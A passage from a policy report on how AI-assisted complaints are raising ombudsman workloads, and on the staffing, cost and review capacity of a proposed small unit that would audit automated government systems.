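### Complaints written with AI

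The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people who need help. The office, which has about 75 staff, opened 492 inquiries, a rise of only 19%, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Inquiries per 100 complaints therefore fell from about 18 to 14. Chatbots may have referred people whose problems the office could not investigate, or the staff may have been too busy to open more inquiries.

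New Zealand's chief ombudsman, John Allen, says more complaints to his office appear to be AI-generated (Office of the Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, 2026). Some lack focus or contain inaccurate details, so they take longer to investigate. His office also recognises that AI helps people who struggle to put a complaint into words, so rejecting AI-written complaints would shut out some of the people an ombudsman most needs to hear from.

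When complaints become more numerous and take longer to handle, the two increases compound. If the number of complaints rises by 20% and each takes 10% longer, the total work rises by 32% (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32). The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2025) had 133 people handling cases in June 2025, including 29 part-time or casual staff. A 32% increase would require about 43 more people. An office under this pressure will be tempted to move its software engineers to handling complaints.

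Parliament should therefore fund the system reviewers separately for several years and bar the office from spending that money on complaints. Charging agencies for each registered system would also raise money, but it would give them another reason to leave systems off the register.

### How many systems a small unit could review

Suppose the unit has 12 people: four lawyers, four engineers, two statisticians and two experienced caseworkers. If each has 200 working days a year after leave and training, the unit has 2,400 days in total. It might need 600 of these to maintain the register, read fault reports and follow up earlier recommendations, which leaves 1,800 for reviews.

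A quick legal and coding check would use three people for four weeks, or 60 working days. A full review would use five people for 20 weeks, or 500 days, plus about 50 to check a random sample of 203 files. The unit could then complete two full reviews and 11 quick checks a year:

2 × 550 + 11 × 60 = 1,760 working days

These times are assumptions, but the total is plausible compared with the Ombudsman's 15 published investigations in 40 months, or 4.5 a year across all subjects. If each of the 64 statutes covered only one system, the unit would need about five years to look at every system once, and some statutes probably cover many more.

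The estimate is sensitive to delays and lost staff. If each full review took 50% longer, the unit would have time for only two quick checks. If the office moved three of the 12 people to complaints and routine work still took 600 days, the unit could complete two full reviews and one quick check, covering three systems instead of 13.

Twelve people would cost roughly A$1.7 million a year at the Ombudsman's average staff cost of about A$139,000. Engineers may cost more, and the unit would need computers and occasional outside experts, so A$2.5 million is a safer estimate. That is about 5% of the office's annual government funding.

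With so few reviews, the unit should choose most systems by how many people they affect and how badly a mistake could hurt those people. It should pick two or three of the quick checks at random, because otherwise an agency could expect to avoid review by understating a system's risk.
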